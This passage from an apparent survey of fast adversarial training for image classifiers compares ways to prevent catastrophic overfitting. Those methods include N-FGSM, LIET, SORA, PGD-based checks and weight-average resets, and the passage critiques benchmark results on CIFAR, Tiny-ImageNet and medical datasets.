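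Gui and colleagues justify this start with the losses on attacked training images. During RS-FGSM training, more and more images had a loss below 0.5 until the network collapsed. With FGSM-MEP, most losses stayed between 1.5 and 3.0 throughout. When they dropped only the roughly 500 images with a loss above 4.5 from RS-FGSM training, final robust accuracy rose from 1.2% to 43.7%. Dropping the roughly 20,000 images with a loss below 1 instead raised it to 44.5%.

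The first result agrees with Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' finding that strong attacks on misclassified images can cause a collapse. Neither result shows that a better start works by narrowing the range of losses, because a network that has not collapsed would also have fewer attacked images with very low losses.

In the TDAT ablation on CIFAR-10, training with batch momentum alone finished at 53.7% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 14.6% without it. Adding TDAT's changes to the labels and loss raised this to 56.9%. The 53.7% is surprisingly high, since FGSM-BP without its penalty reached only 44.4% under PGD-50 in Jia and colleagues' tests, and averaging the starting perturbations seems too small a change to explain the gap. The ablation has no AutoAttack scores, so part of the gain could disappear under a stronger attack.

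### LIET and label information

Pan and Yao describe LIET, which Pan, Tang and colleagues proposed in 2025, as a way to prevent collapse by removing label information during training. Label information is any pattern in a perturbation that reveals the image's correct class. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so its perturbations can contain such a pattern. Starting later attacks from a saved perturbation can carry the pattern into them. If the network learns to recognize the pattern, it can classify the training images correctly without becoming robust.

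Gui and colleagues' measurements show how this might look in practice. After RS-FGSM collapsed, the attack caused the network to correctly classify most of the images that it misclassified without an attack.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, training with class-based universal perturbations gave about the same robustness as training with a single perturbation for all classes. Sharing a start among all images of a class therefore does not seem to do much harm when the penalty is also present, although such a start would seem especially likely to reveal the label. LIET used 4.61 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, so it also avoids the extra memory that FGSM-PGI needs.

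## PGD checks that stop, repair or rewind a run

The methods described so far change every training attack to prevent catastrophic overfitting. A training program can instead keep a fast attack and intervene only when a PGD check shows that robust accuracy has dropped.

### Stopping the run

Wong and colleagues used the simplest check. At the end of each epoch, the program attacks one batch of training images with PGD-5 from a single starting point. If accuracy suddenly drops, the program stops training and keeps the network from before the drop. They gave no numerical threshold, but a fall from about 40% to nearly zero is easy to recognise. The check needs no held-out images because a collapsed network also fails on training images under the same attack.

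The check also takes little time. It needs about six forward and backward passes on batches of 128 images, compared with about 780 for an epoch of RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10.

The table shows what stopping saved on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM, full run | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Plain FGSM, stopped | 71.1 | 38.9 | 7.9 |
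| RS-FGSM, step 16/255, full run | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| RS-FGSM, step 16/255, stopped | 70.9 | 40.4 | 8.8 |
| RS-FGSM, step 10/255, full run | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |

The stopped networks are far better than the collapsed ones, but they trail the last row by about 13 points in clean accuracy and six or seven in robust accuracy. Judging by the training times, they stopped after about 19 and 22 of the 30 planned epochs, when the learning rate was still around half its peak or higher. Networks usually gain a lot of accuracy as the learning rate falls, and these two missed most of that stage.

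The timing of the collapse therefore matters a great deal. Li and colleagues did 25 long RS-FGSM runs, all of which collapsed, with a tenfold drop in the learning rate at epoch 50. The best checkpoints were worse than those from ordinary 30-epoch training when the collapse came before the drop, and better when it came after.

At large budgets, training collapses early. In *Supplementary Material for "Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence"*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained RS-FGSM at 16/255 on a 30-epoch schedule whose learning rate first drops at epoch 20. Training collapsed at epoch 8, and the network they kept had 60.1% clean accuracy and 15.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method, which adds a penalty to limit how much the loss changes between epochs, avoided the collapse on the same schedule and reached 66.8% clean accuracy and 18.8% under AutoAttack. The penalty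 may help in other ways, so the difference is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost by stopping.

A longer schedule did not help RS-FGSM at this budget. Over three runs of 110 epochs, its best checkpoints averaged 50.1% clean and 14.8% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 65.3% and 26.3% for PGD training.

Zhao and colleagues also object that testing the network after every epoch takes too long, which may be true of a full evaluation but not of a check on a single batch. Their first objection, that early stopping can only return a network that training has already produced, is more serious. The same limit applies to choosing the best checkpoint after a run has finished, as Pan and Yao's benchmark does.

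### Repairing the network with PGD batches

Li and colleagues wanted the run to continue, and they based their repair on the observation that RS-FGSM can recover from brief collapses. To detect these collapses, they measured robust accuracy every 10 batches over the last five epochs of two 30-epoch runs. One run collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered. The other had looked healthy throughout, but the more frequent measurements showed that its accuracy also dropped suddenly, then recovered almost immediately.

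A collapsed network therefore seems to differ from one that never learned to be robust, because it can regain its robustness quickly. Li and colleagues replaced the luck of a good random start with a deliberate repair:

1. Train with RS-FGSM.
2. Every 20 batches, measure PGD accuracy on a random batch of held-out images.
3. If accuracy is more than 10 percentage points below the previous check, train on PGD-10 images for the next 20 batches.
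4. Return to RS-FGSM.

On CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower to begin with, they used a threshold of 5 points.

RS-FGSM needed far fewer repairs than plain FGSM, so they kept its random start.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, 30 epochs | 83.4 | 46.1 | 12 |
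| RS-FGSM with repair, long schedule | 83.5 | 48.4 | 28 |
| RS-FGSM with repair, then PGD | 83.2 | 53.1 | 41 |
| PGD | 83.4 | 51.7 | 166 |

The repair raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and more than doubled the training time, mainly because the run lasted longer. With a WideResNet-34-10, the gain was 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, training took 70% longer and robust accuracy barely changed, going from 19.96% to 20.05%.

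These comparisons change both the schedule and the repair. Some of the long RS-FGSM runs beat the short schedule without repair, as long as they stopped in time. Li and colleagues do not compare repair with early stopping on the same schedule, which would show how much the repair itself adds.

The third row of the table shows the most useful result. The network trained for 70 epochs with RS-FGSM and repair at a budget of 4/255, then for fewer than ten epochs with PGD at 8/255. It was more robust than a network trained with PGD throughout, and training took a quarter of the time. The smaller early budget explains only part of the gain in robustness, because the same change of budget raised the accuracy of PGD training to just 52.1%.

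Li and colleagues tested whether a network repaired with PGD had learned to resist only PGD. Just after a repair, the network's accuracy was 40.2% under PGD-10, 39.4% under PGD-50-10, and 41.1% and 38.7% under two attacks of other kinds, so its robustness was not limited to PGD.

The rule for starting a repair compares each check only with the one before, so it can miss a slower fall. In the collapse that Pan tracked closely, accuracy fell by about 9 points every 20 batches, just under the threshold. The program can also return to RS-FGSM before the network has recovered, because if 20 PGD batches do not restore it, the next check compares one low score with another.

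Small samples also cause false alarms. If each check used a new batch of 128 images, chance would produce a drop of more than 10 points in about 1 in 20 checks, or about once per epoch. A false alarm does not harm the network, but it triggers 20 unnecessary batches of PGD training.

The checks also take time. Li and colleagues say that an epoch takes as long as it does with ordinary RS-FGSM, but a PGD-10 check on 128 images every 20 batches would increase computation by about a quarter. They may have used a check that needs less computation.

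A repaired network can collapse again because the training attack has not changed. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried repairing collapsed networks by training them on unaltered images instead of PGD images. The collapse went away for a while and then tended to return. They compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They argue that a collapsed network recognises class-specific patterns in the FGSM perturbations, and that training without perturbations makes it rely more on the content of the images again. The network can then relearn the patterns once FGSM training resumes.

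### Going back and changing the attack

Golgooni and colleagues start training with a low q, the fraction of gradient entries that ZeroGrad drops, and save checkpoints along the way. When accuracy on held-out images shows a collapse, the program returns to the last checkpoint before it, raises q, and continues training.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training needed only one increase, from 0.25 to 0.45, to finish 100 epochs. Golgooni and colleagues see this as an advantage over early stopping, which ends training while the network could still improve.

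Their results do not show that advantage. The best robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 run was 42.3%, while ZeroGrad reached 47.2% in 102 epochs with q = 0.45 from the start, and 47.6% in 30 epochs with q = 0.35. The paper does not explain the gap. At 16/255, the method and settings chosen by hand both reached 19.3% robust accuracy. Going back to a checkpoint is a reasonable way to find a value of q that avoids collapse, but starting a new run with that value seems to work better.

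### How the weights drift during a collapse

Pan proposed going back to the weight average instead of a saved checkpoint. The average changes a little after every batch:

new average = 0.9995 · old average + 0.0005 · current weights

The reason for using averaged weights comes from the plain FGSM run that Pan retrained to study a collapse. Every 100 batches, Pan saved both the current weights and their average. While the current network collapsed, the averaged network's PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00 for the current network, but stayed at or above 0.75 for the averaged one.

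Pan then measured what lies between the two sets of weights. For 12 pairs saved around the collapse, six before it and six after, he tested networks along the line

w(a) = average + a · (current weights − average)

with a going from 0 to 1. He recomputed the training attack for each network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with most of the fall beyond a = 0.6.

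Pan concludes that the training loss barely changes when the weights move in this direction. The weights can therefore drift along it by chance, and training does not push them back.

The loss may be more sensitive than the 7.5% suggests. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which mixes the correct label with equal shares of all the classes. With ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included this smoothing, 7.5% of a typical value of 1.9 would be about a sixth of the range between these two values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw FGSM accuracy double during a collapse, which should lower the training loss noticeably. The measurements are good evidence that training does not resist the drift, but they do not rule out that training slightly favours it.

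The drift is also spread across the network, so resetting a few layers is not enough. Restoring healthy values to the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse.

Pan argues that the average stays robust because random drift cancels out over time. The informal proof combines two incompatible assumptions. If the weights drift ever further, as in a random walk, their average drifts too, only more slowly. If they fluctuate around a fixed point, their average settles, but the weights never move far.

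Delay explains much of the effect, even if none of the drift cancels. Weights from the last 75 batches make up less than 4% of the average, and weights from the last full epoch, about 380 batches, make up about 17%. The average of a collapsed run should therefore collapse later than the run itself, and it often does. In the benchmark's CIFAR-100 runs, the averaged network collapsed 1 to 29 epochs after the current one in all nine cases that Pan could recover. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of 11 runs and didn't collapse before training ended in the other seven. Delay alone may not account for those seven, so some of the drift may also cancel.

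### Resetting to the weight average

Pan's rule checks PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with the averaged weights and continues training with the same attack. The rule allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. The wait prevents another reset straight away, since the averaged network often scores below the earlier best.

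The benchmark already runs this check to choose a checkpoint, so Pan counts the reset as adding no computation. Where the check isn't already run, adding it would increase the computation of RS-FGSM by roughly a tenth.

The reset works only when the average is still robust, so Pan designed a training method to keep it that way. Its attack takes a single step from random noise and is clipped to the budget. The loss adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, one computed for each image and the other over the whole batch. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.1%. With it, none of four runs collapsed, and mean accuracy was 50.45%.

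Pan set the threshold at 8 points, about halfway between the largest drop in healthy runs and the smallest drop at the start of a collapse. Accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, but it was at least 9.6 points below in the first abnormal epoch of each collapse.

The table shows what happened with other thresholds.

| Threshold, in points | AutoAttack accuracy of each run (%) |
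|---|---|
| 3 | 50.42, 49.90, 50.54 |
| 5 | 50.72, 50.43, 50.57, 50.63 |
| 8 | 50.19, 50.40, 50.61, 50.60 |
| 10 | 7.94 |
| 12 | 50.40, 7.84 |

The runs that ended at 50.61% and 7.94% used the same seed and were identical up to epoch 18. In the run that ended at 50.61%, a threshold of 8 detected the collapse at epoch 19. The other run used a threshold of 10, which triggered a reset one epoch later, when the average already contained too many collapsed weights.

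Unnecessary resets did much less damage. A threshold of 3 caused two to five per run, and accuracy barely changed. A threshold of 5 would therefore be safer than 8, which is only 1.6 points below the smallest collapse Pan observed.

### What the controls show

Control experiments support the idea that the reset itself saves the run. Resetting the same seed at epoch 18, without any check, gave 49.99%, which shows that the check only determines when to reset. A fixed reset isn't usable in practice because nobody knows in advance when a run will collapse. When Pan's program changed the loss instead of the weights after the drop, the run ended at 7.05%.

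Pan also tried pulling the weights towards the average throughout training, pulling harder as the two networks' outputs diverged. A weak pull worked in four runs out of five. In the fifth, robustness declined slowly and those outputs hardly changed, so the pull never took effect. A stronger pull ruined training, probably because it also undid useful changes to the weights.

Zhao and colleagues had more success in their smooth-convergence experiments with a constant pull, a penalty on the distance between the current weights and the average of earlier epochs' weights. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, RS-FGSM with this penalty finished with 16.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, while ordinary RS-FGSM finished at zero. Replacing the training weights with a running average throughout did less well, so the strength of the pull evidently needs care. On CIFAR-100 at 12/255, the replacement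 gave 31% to 38% clean accuracy, compared with 49.9% for their main method.

The evidence for Pan's reset rule is weaker than the results first suggest. Only one of the four main CIFAR-10 runs triggered any resets (three according to the text, four according to a table). Without the rule, seeds 1 and 2 had collapsed. With it, seed 1 finished at 50.40% without any resets, so something else must have prevented collapse in that run. Pan notes that even adding extra measurements changes the random numbers used in training, and therefore which seeds collapse. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing without resets, all four would avoid collapse about 6% of the time.

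The rule did not trigger in the main runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet either, so the good results there come from the penalties. The clearest evidence for the reset comes from a single seed, which Pan tested with several thresholds and controls.

The reset also does not fix plain FGSM. Its weight average stays robust during the collapse but gradually follows the weights afterwards. With the reset, plain FGSM reached 38.3% under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's result from keeping the best checkpoint. Without a limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 in 100 epochs. A version of Pan's method that uses less compute also failed on all three seeds because it never became steadily robust. The rule suits methods that are mostly stable and collapse only occasionally.

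### How strong the check must be

All of these methods depend on detecting the collapse, and a weak attack can miss it, as PGD-3 did in Pan's plain FGSM run. PGD-3's three steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget. The loss of a collapsed network can also be nearly flat around an image, which gives a short attack little gradient to follow. The PGD-5 check by Wong and colleagues detected the collapses in their experiments, but it has less margin for error than PGD-10.

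Signals that take less compute are less reliable. Clean accuracy rises during a collapse, and the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy can reach 15 points in a healthy run. In the benchmark's 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, statistics measuring unusual variation between epochs triggered a warning in only three.

More frequent measurements give some warning. In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy dropped. Computing this similarity requires running PGD, but Teymourian and colleagues propose a signal, PertAlign, that needs no extra passes and could trigger a stronger check.

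Even PGD-10 was not always strong enough to reveal a collapse. One collapsed network scored 43.2% under PGD-10 on the held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The collapse was visible in the cosine, which had fallen to 0.055.

In another run, neither signal revealed the problem. At the end of training, held-out PGD-10 accuracy was 59.2% and the cosine was 0.854, but accuracy on test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the held-out images, which would be surprising because training never updates the weights on those images. The comparison also changes both the images and the attack, and the large difference between PGD-50 and AutoAttack suggests gradient masking that PGD-10 could not overcome. The high cosine does not rule this out, since both attacks may have followed the same misleading gradient. Running AutoAttack on the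 same held-out images would distinguish the two explanations. If masking is the cause, an occasional AutoAttack check on a few hundred images would catch this kind of collapse.

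## The fixes compared under equal conditions

The results so far come from papers that used different networks, training lengths and ways of choosing the final network. In 2026, two groups compared many of the methods under common settings. Pan and Yao tested 21 methods on three standard datasets, and Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA and competing methods on six datasets, including two of medical images. N-FGSM did well in both studies, except on one medical dataset where it lost nearly all its robustness.

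### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each method ran for 100 epochs with three seeds and a budget of 8/255, using the same batch size, learning-rate schedule, crops and flips. No method used extra or synthetic images.

Every method also used label smoothing of 0.4 and a weight average with a decay of 0.9995, except that PGD training appears both with and without the weight average.

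After each epoch, the program measured PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet). The final tests used the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on these images. The first table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
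| FGSM | 69.2 ± 1.0 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 33 | 1.39 |
| RS-FGSM | 77.7 ± 4.7 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 32 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 ± 2.3 | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 32 | 1.39 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.9 ± 3.1 | 45.9 ± 2.2 | 32 | 1.39 |
| SSAT | 84.8 ± 2.2 | 38.3 ± 1.6 | 35 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 0.1 | 44 | 2.54 |
| LIET | 80.7 ± 0.5 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 43 | 1.40 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 94 | 2.01 |
| PGD | 85.4 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 116 | 1.30 |
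| PGD, weight average | 82.4 ± 0.3 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 117 | 1.39 |

The same methods gave these results on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0 ± 7.1 | 14.9 ± 3.8 | 135 | 4.56 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.9 ± 3.3 | 16.3 ± 0.7 | 135 | 4.56 |
| N-FGSM | 47.5 ± 1.6 | 18.8 ± 0.1 | 136 | 4.56 |
| ZeroGrad | 46.1 ± 4.0 | 18.2 ± 1.1 | 137 | 4.56 |
| SSAT | 59.8 ± 0.7 | 11.9 ± 0.1 | 158 | 4.58 |
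| FGSM-PGI | 47.9 ± 1.0 | 19.6 ± 0.1 | 187 | 18.57 |
| LIET | 44.8 ± 0.1 | 19.9 ± 0.1 | 191 | 4.61 |
| GradAlign | 45.4 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 0.2 | 599 | 6.76 |
| PGD | 51.4 ± 0.2 | 17.0 ± 0.1 | 476 | 4.47 |
| PGD, weight average | 48.1 ± 1.0 | 19.8 ± 0.2 | 476 | 4.56 |

### What the scores measure

These scores are for the best network each method reached, even if training later collapsed. Plain FGSM's 37.3% on CIFAR-10 probably comes from networks saved around epoch 20, when Pan's reruns collapsed with most of training still to come. That would also explain the networks' low clean accuracy of 69%.

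A small standard deviation across runs does not rule out a collapse. FGSM's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is only 0.3 points, probably because its runs all failed at about the same time.

RS-FGSM's standard deviation of 5.3 points probably reflects an early collapse in one of its three runs. Two runs at about 46% and one at about 37% would produce the method's mean and standard deviation, and plain FGSM also scores about 37%.

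Weight averaging helps most in runs that collapse, because the averaged weights often stay robust, as Pan found. The benchmark therefore makes unstable methods look better than they would in ordinary use, although Pan and Yao describe the averaging as neutral because every method uses it.

Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy can also pick a network that only appears robust. Networks trained with ELLE as a penalty averaged 50.7% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would give that AutoAttack mean and standard deviation.

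SSAT's accuracy also depends heavily on the attack used to test it. On CIFAR-10 it fell 13 points, from 51.5% under PGD-50 to 38.3% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM's accuracy fell five points. Gradient masking probably explains part of SSAT's PGD score.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. That conclusion depends heavily on whether PGD uses weight averaging, which raises its accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10. No single-step method in the benchmark beat PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET beat it by only 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The single-step methods still came close in less than half the time.

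Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include ATAS, MultiGrad or SORA. Pan helped develop LIET and the methods that start from universal perturbations, so the benchmark is not fully independent. This probably matters little for the main ranking, because FGSM-PGI, which other researchers developed, scored within 0.4 points of LIET on all three datasets.

The Tiny-ImageNet results also leave out N-AAER, which adds a penalty to N-FGSM for images whose loss falls under attack. Pan later listed its Tiny-ImageNet score as 8.7% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so at least one run must have failed badly.

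### Which differences exceed the spread

Each method was run with three seeds, and several of the differences in average robust accuracy are not clearly larger than the standard deviations, so they are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

On CIFAR-10, LIET and FGSM-PGI are effectively tied. Both trail PGD with weight averaging by about half a point. This small gap is probably real, since it is at least three times each method's standard deviation. FGSM-PGI leads N-FGSM by 2.1 points, which is clearly larger than the spread.

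N-FGSM and GradAlign are also tied on CIFAR-10, but GradAlign takes nearly three times as long. ZeroGrad's average is 1.8 points below N-FGSM's, but this gap is smaller than ZeroGrad's standard deviation. SSAT is not clearly more robust than plain FGSM.

On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM beats GradAlign by 0.9 points and RS-FGSM by 2.5, both well outside the spread, but its lead over ZeroGrad is still too small to be meaningful. LIET is ahead of FGSM-PGI by 0.3 points, about three standard deviations, and level with averaged PGD.

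On CIFAR-100, GradAlign scored 25.4%, ZeroGrad 25.0% and N-FGSM 24.9% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM's standard deviation was 0.5 points, so the differences are too small to rank the three methods. FGSM-PGI reached 26.3%, LIET 26.6% and averaged PGD 26.9%.

FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty to the loss, so its lead over N-FGSM does not show that its starting point is better. In the benchmark, adding the smooth-convergence penalty to RS-FGSM without changing the attack raised its score on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points to 48.6%, 0.9 points above N-FGSM. But N-AAER's penalty did not make N-FGSM more robust on either CIFAR dataset.

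Pan has since reported higher scores under the same protocol for a method that uses two penalties and resets the weights to their average. It reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.25 and 0.7 points higher than averaged PGD. Pan tuned the penalties separately for each dataset, so some of the lead may come from this.

### SORA's tests on more datasets and networks

Teymourian and colleagues used Wong and colleagues' training setup on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-100, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST. TissueMNIST contains grayscale images of kidney cells in eight classes. They reduced the budget to 3/255 for TissueMNIST and used 8/255 for the other datasets.

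The networks were ResNet-18, PreAct ResNet-18, WideResNet28-10 and SENet-18, a ResNet that learns how much weight to give each of its feature channels. Most results are averages over three seeds. Each method ran with its developers' recommended settings where these existed, and SORA's settings stayed the same throughout.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent. The first five columns are for a PreAct ResNet-18 and the last is for a WideResNet28-10. A dash marks a missing result.

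| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST | CIFAR-100, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RS-FGSM | 42.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 15.0 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 44.0 ± 0.2 | 21.8 ± 0.2 | 15.8 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 48.2 ± 0.1 | 23.7 ± 0.3 |
| ZeroGrad | 43.1 ± 0.2 | 20.8 ± 0.3 | 14.9 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
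| MultiGrad | 43.3 ± 0.3 | 21.5 ± 0.1 | 15.3 ± 0.1 | 24.9 ± 5.4 | 15.9 ± 22.3 | 23.1 ± 0.1 |
| ATAS | 37.3 ± 0.4 | 17.2 ± 0.2 | – | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 ± 3.3 |
| SORA | 43.8 ± 0.3 | 21.6 ± 0.2 | 15.4 ± 0.1 | 35.5 ± 1.6 | 47.1 ± 0.6 | 23.8 ± 0.1 |
| GradAlign | 42.5 ± 0.4 | 20.7 ± 0.2 | 14.8 ± 0.2 | 0.8 ± 1.1 | 15.5 ± 21.9 | 7.7 ± 10.8 |
| PGD-2 | 42.3 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 0.2 | 14.8 ± 0.1 | 40.8 ± 0.2 | 46.8 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 0.1 |
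| PGD-10 | 46.2 ± 0.2 | 22.9 ± 0.1 | – | 50.7 ± 0.5 | 48.6 ± 0.2 | 25.2 ± 0.3 |

Plain FGSM scored zero on CIFAR-10 in these tests but 37.3% in the benchmark, where checkpoint selection hid collapses. The methods that did not collapse also scored lower in these tests. N-FGSM reached 44.0%, compared with 47.8% in the benchmark, which used longer training, weight averaging and label smoothing. That 3.8-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between the methods that did not collapse.

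On the two CIFAR datasets, the accuracy of SORA and N-FGSM under AutoAttack differed by at most 0.3 points with all four networks. SORA's clean accuracy was about one point higher.

The methods differed most on PathMNIST. With a PreAct ResNet-18, N-FGSM's accuracy fell to 1.90%, while SORA reached 35.54%. SORA also led by 16 to 30 points with the other three networks. Always predicting the most common class would score 18.64%. Under PGD-10, N-FGSM's accuracy in the same PreAct ResNet-18 runs averaged 18.8%, which greatly overstated its robustness.

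N-FGSM beat SORA in some of Teymourian and colleagues' own tests, although they say that SORA is the only fast method to match or surpass the best results in every setting. On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM led by about one point with both an ordinary and a PreAct ResNet-18. With a WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM reached 16.6% and SORA 14.3%, a difference well outside the spread. SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher there, so its training attack may have been too weak.

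PGD-2 also beat SORA on PathMNIST by 5.3 points, though it takes more computation.

On ImageNet-100, SORA reached 57.3% clean accuracy and 18.6% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 49.4% and 15.5%. These are single runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

MultiGrad did better on PathMNIST than the other single-step rivals in the table, but it was unreliable on TissueMNIST. Its means and standard deviations there imply that two of three runs collapsed to near zero with a PreAct ResNet-18, one of three with a SENet, and none with a ResNet-18.

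ZeroGrad and RS-FGSM both scored zero on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet. ZeroGrad may have failed because Teymourian and colleagues dropped too few gradient entries. They dropped 35%, but Golgooni and colleagues had needed to drop 45% for a wide network on that dataset.

ATAS was again far weaker than in its original paper. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its AutoAttack accuracy was 38.1%, compared with the 45.4% that Huang and colleagues reported. With a PreAct ResNet-18 at a budget of 12/255, its PGD-10 accuracy was 12.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Huang and colleagues reported 30.6% at that budget under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD-10.

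Zhao, Ding and colleagues also found ATAS to be weak, so two groups have now failed to reproduce its results. In both cases, unusually high clean accuracy suggests a weak training attack. Neither result shows whether the method or the implementation is at fault.

The choice of method hardly mattered for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where even plain FGSM avoided collapse and most methods scored within half a point of 22% under AutoAttack. The method mattered more on PathMNIST, where the transformer scored 25.7% with SORA, 7.5% with N-FGSM and 43.1% with PGD-2. These transformer results also come from single runs.

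### The search for better settings

N-FGSM and the other rival methods might have failed on PathMNIST because their settings did not suit it, so Teymourian and colleagues searched for better ones. The table gives PGD-10 accuracy in percent for a PreAct ResNet-18. The last column shows how the best PathMNIST setting performed on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Settings tried | PathMNIST, usual setting | PathMNIST, best setting | CIFAR-10, same setting |
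|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.8 | 37.1 | 39.8 |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.7 | 16.4 | – |
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.8 | 8.7 | – |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| SORA | 27 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 45.2 |

N-FGSM improved the most, when its step was halved to 4/255. Shortening the step to 6/255 had raised accuracy to 27.6%, so an even shorter step might have helped further. Widening the noise to three times the budget gave only 20.6%. The failure therefore seems to come mainly from the step length, as it did for the wide network on SVHN.

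They report no AutoAttack results for the shorter step. PGD-10 greatly overstated the robustness of N-FGSM's default on PathMNIST, so the 37.1% may also be too high.

Teymourian and colleagues searched too narrow a range of settings to rule out ZeroGrad or GradAlign. They conclude that no fraction of dropped entries makes ZeroGrad robust on PathMNIST, but they tested it only with its long step of 16/255. They tried GradAlign penalties from 0.2 to 1.0, but Kim and colleagues had needed ten times the default penalty on Tiny ImageNet, which would be 2.0.

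A penalty of 4,000 gave ELLE 43.1% on PathMNIST and 44.3% on CIFAR-10, close to its best result on each, despite their claim that the settings that suit it on PathMNIST do not suit it on CIFAR-10. But ELLE was less robust than SORA on CIFAR-10 at every penalty they tried, and it took about twice the time and three times the memory.

SORA's advantage on PathMNIST comes partly from being tuned on that dataset. Teymourian and colleagues, who designed SORA, published more trials for it than for any other method, though they say they spent at least as much time tuning many of the others.

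TissueMNIST is a fairer test in this respect, because no method was tuned on it. SORA and N-FGSM both avoided collapse there, and N-FGSM was slightly more robust. SORA's fixed settings therefore transfer to new data, but the evidence that they transfer better than N-FGSM's comes mainly from PathMNIST.

### Computation, memory and tuning

The next table compares what each method needs, with added computation and memory measured against plain FGSM.

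| Method | What it changes | Added computation | Added memory | Main settings | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | Wider noise, no clipping | Almost none | None | Noise width, step | PathMNIST; some wide networks at large budgets |
| SSAT | Length of each perturbation | One forward pass per checkpoint | Little | Number of checkpoints | Short schedules; CIFAR-100; 12/255 and above |
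| ATAS | Step for each image, starting point | Almost none | One perturbation per training image | Longest step, sensitivity to gradient size, reset interval | Both medical datasets; 12/255 in one later test |
| SORA | Step for each batch | Almost none | None | Longest step, scale, averaging rate | Weak on Tiny-ImageNet with a wide network |
| ZeroGrad | Drops small gradient entries | Almost none | None | Fraction dropped, step | Wide networks; both medical datasets; weak at 16/255 |
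| MultiGrad | Drops entries whose signs disagree | Two more gradients | Three copies of the batch | Number of copies, step | 16/255; some TissueMNIST runs |
| FGSM-PGI | Starting point, plus a penalty | About a third more time | Two stored values per pixel value of every training image | Penalty strength, step, decay | Memory on large datasets |
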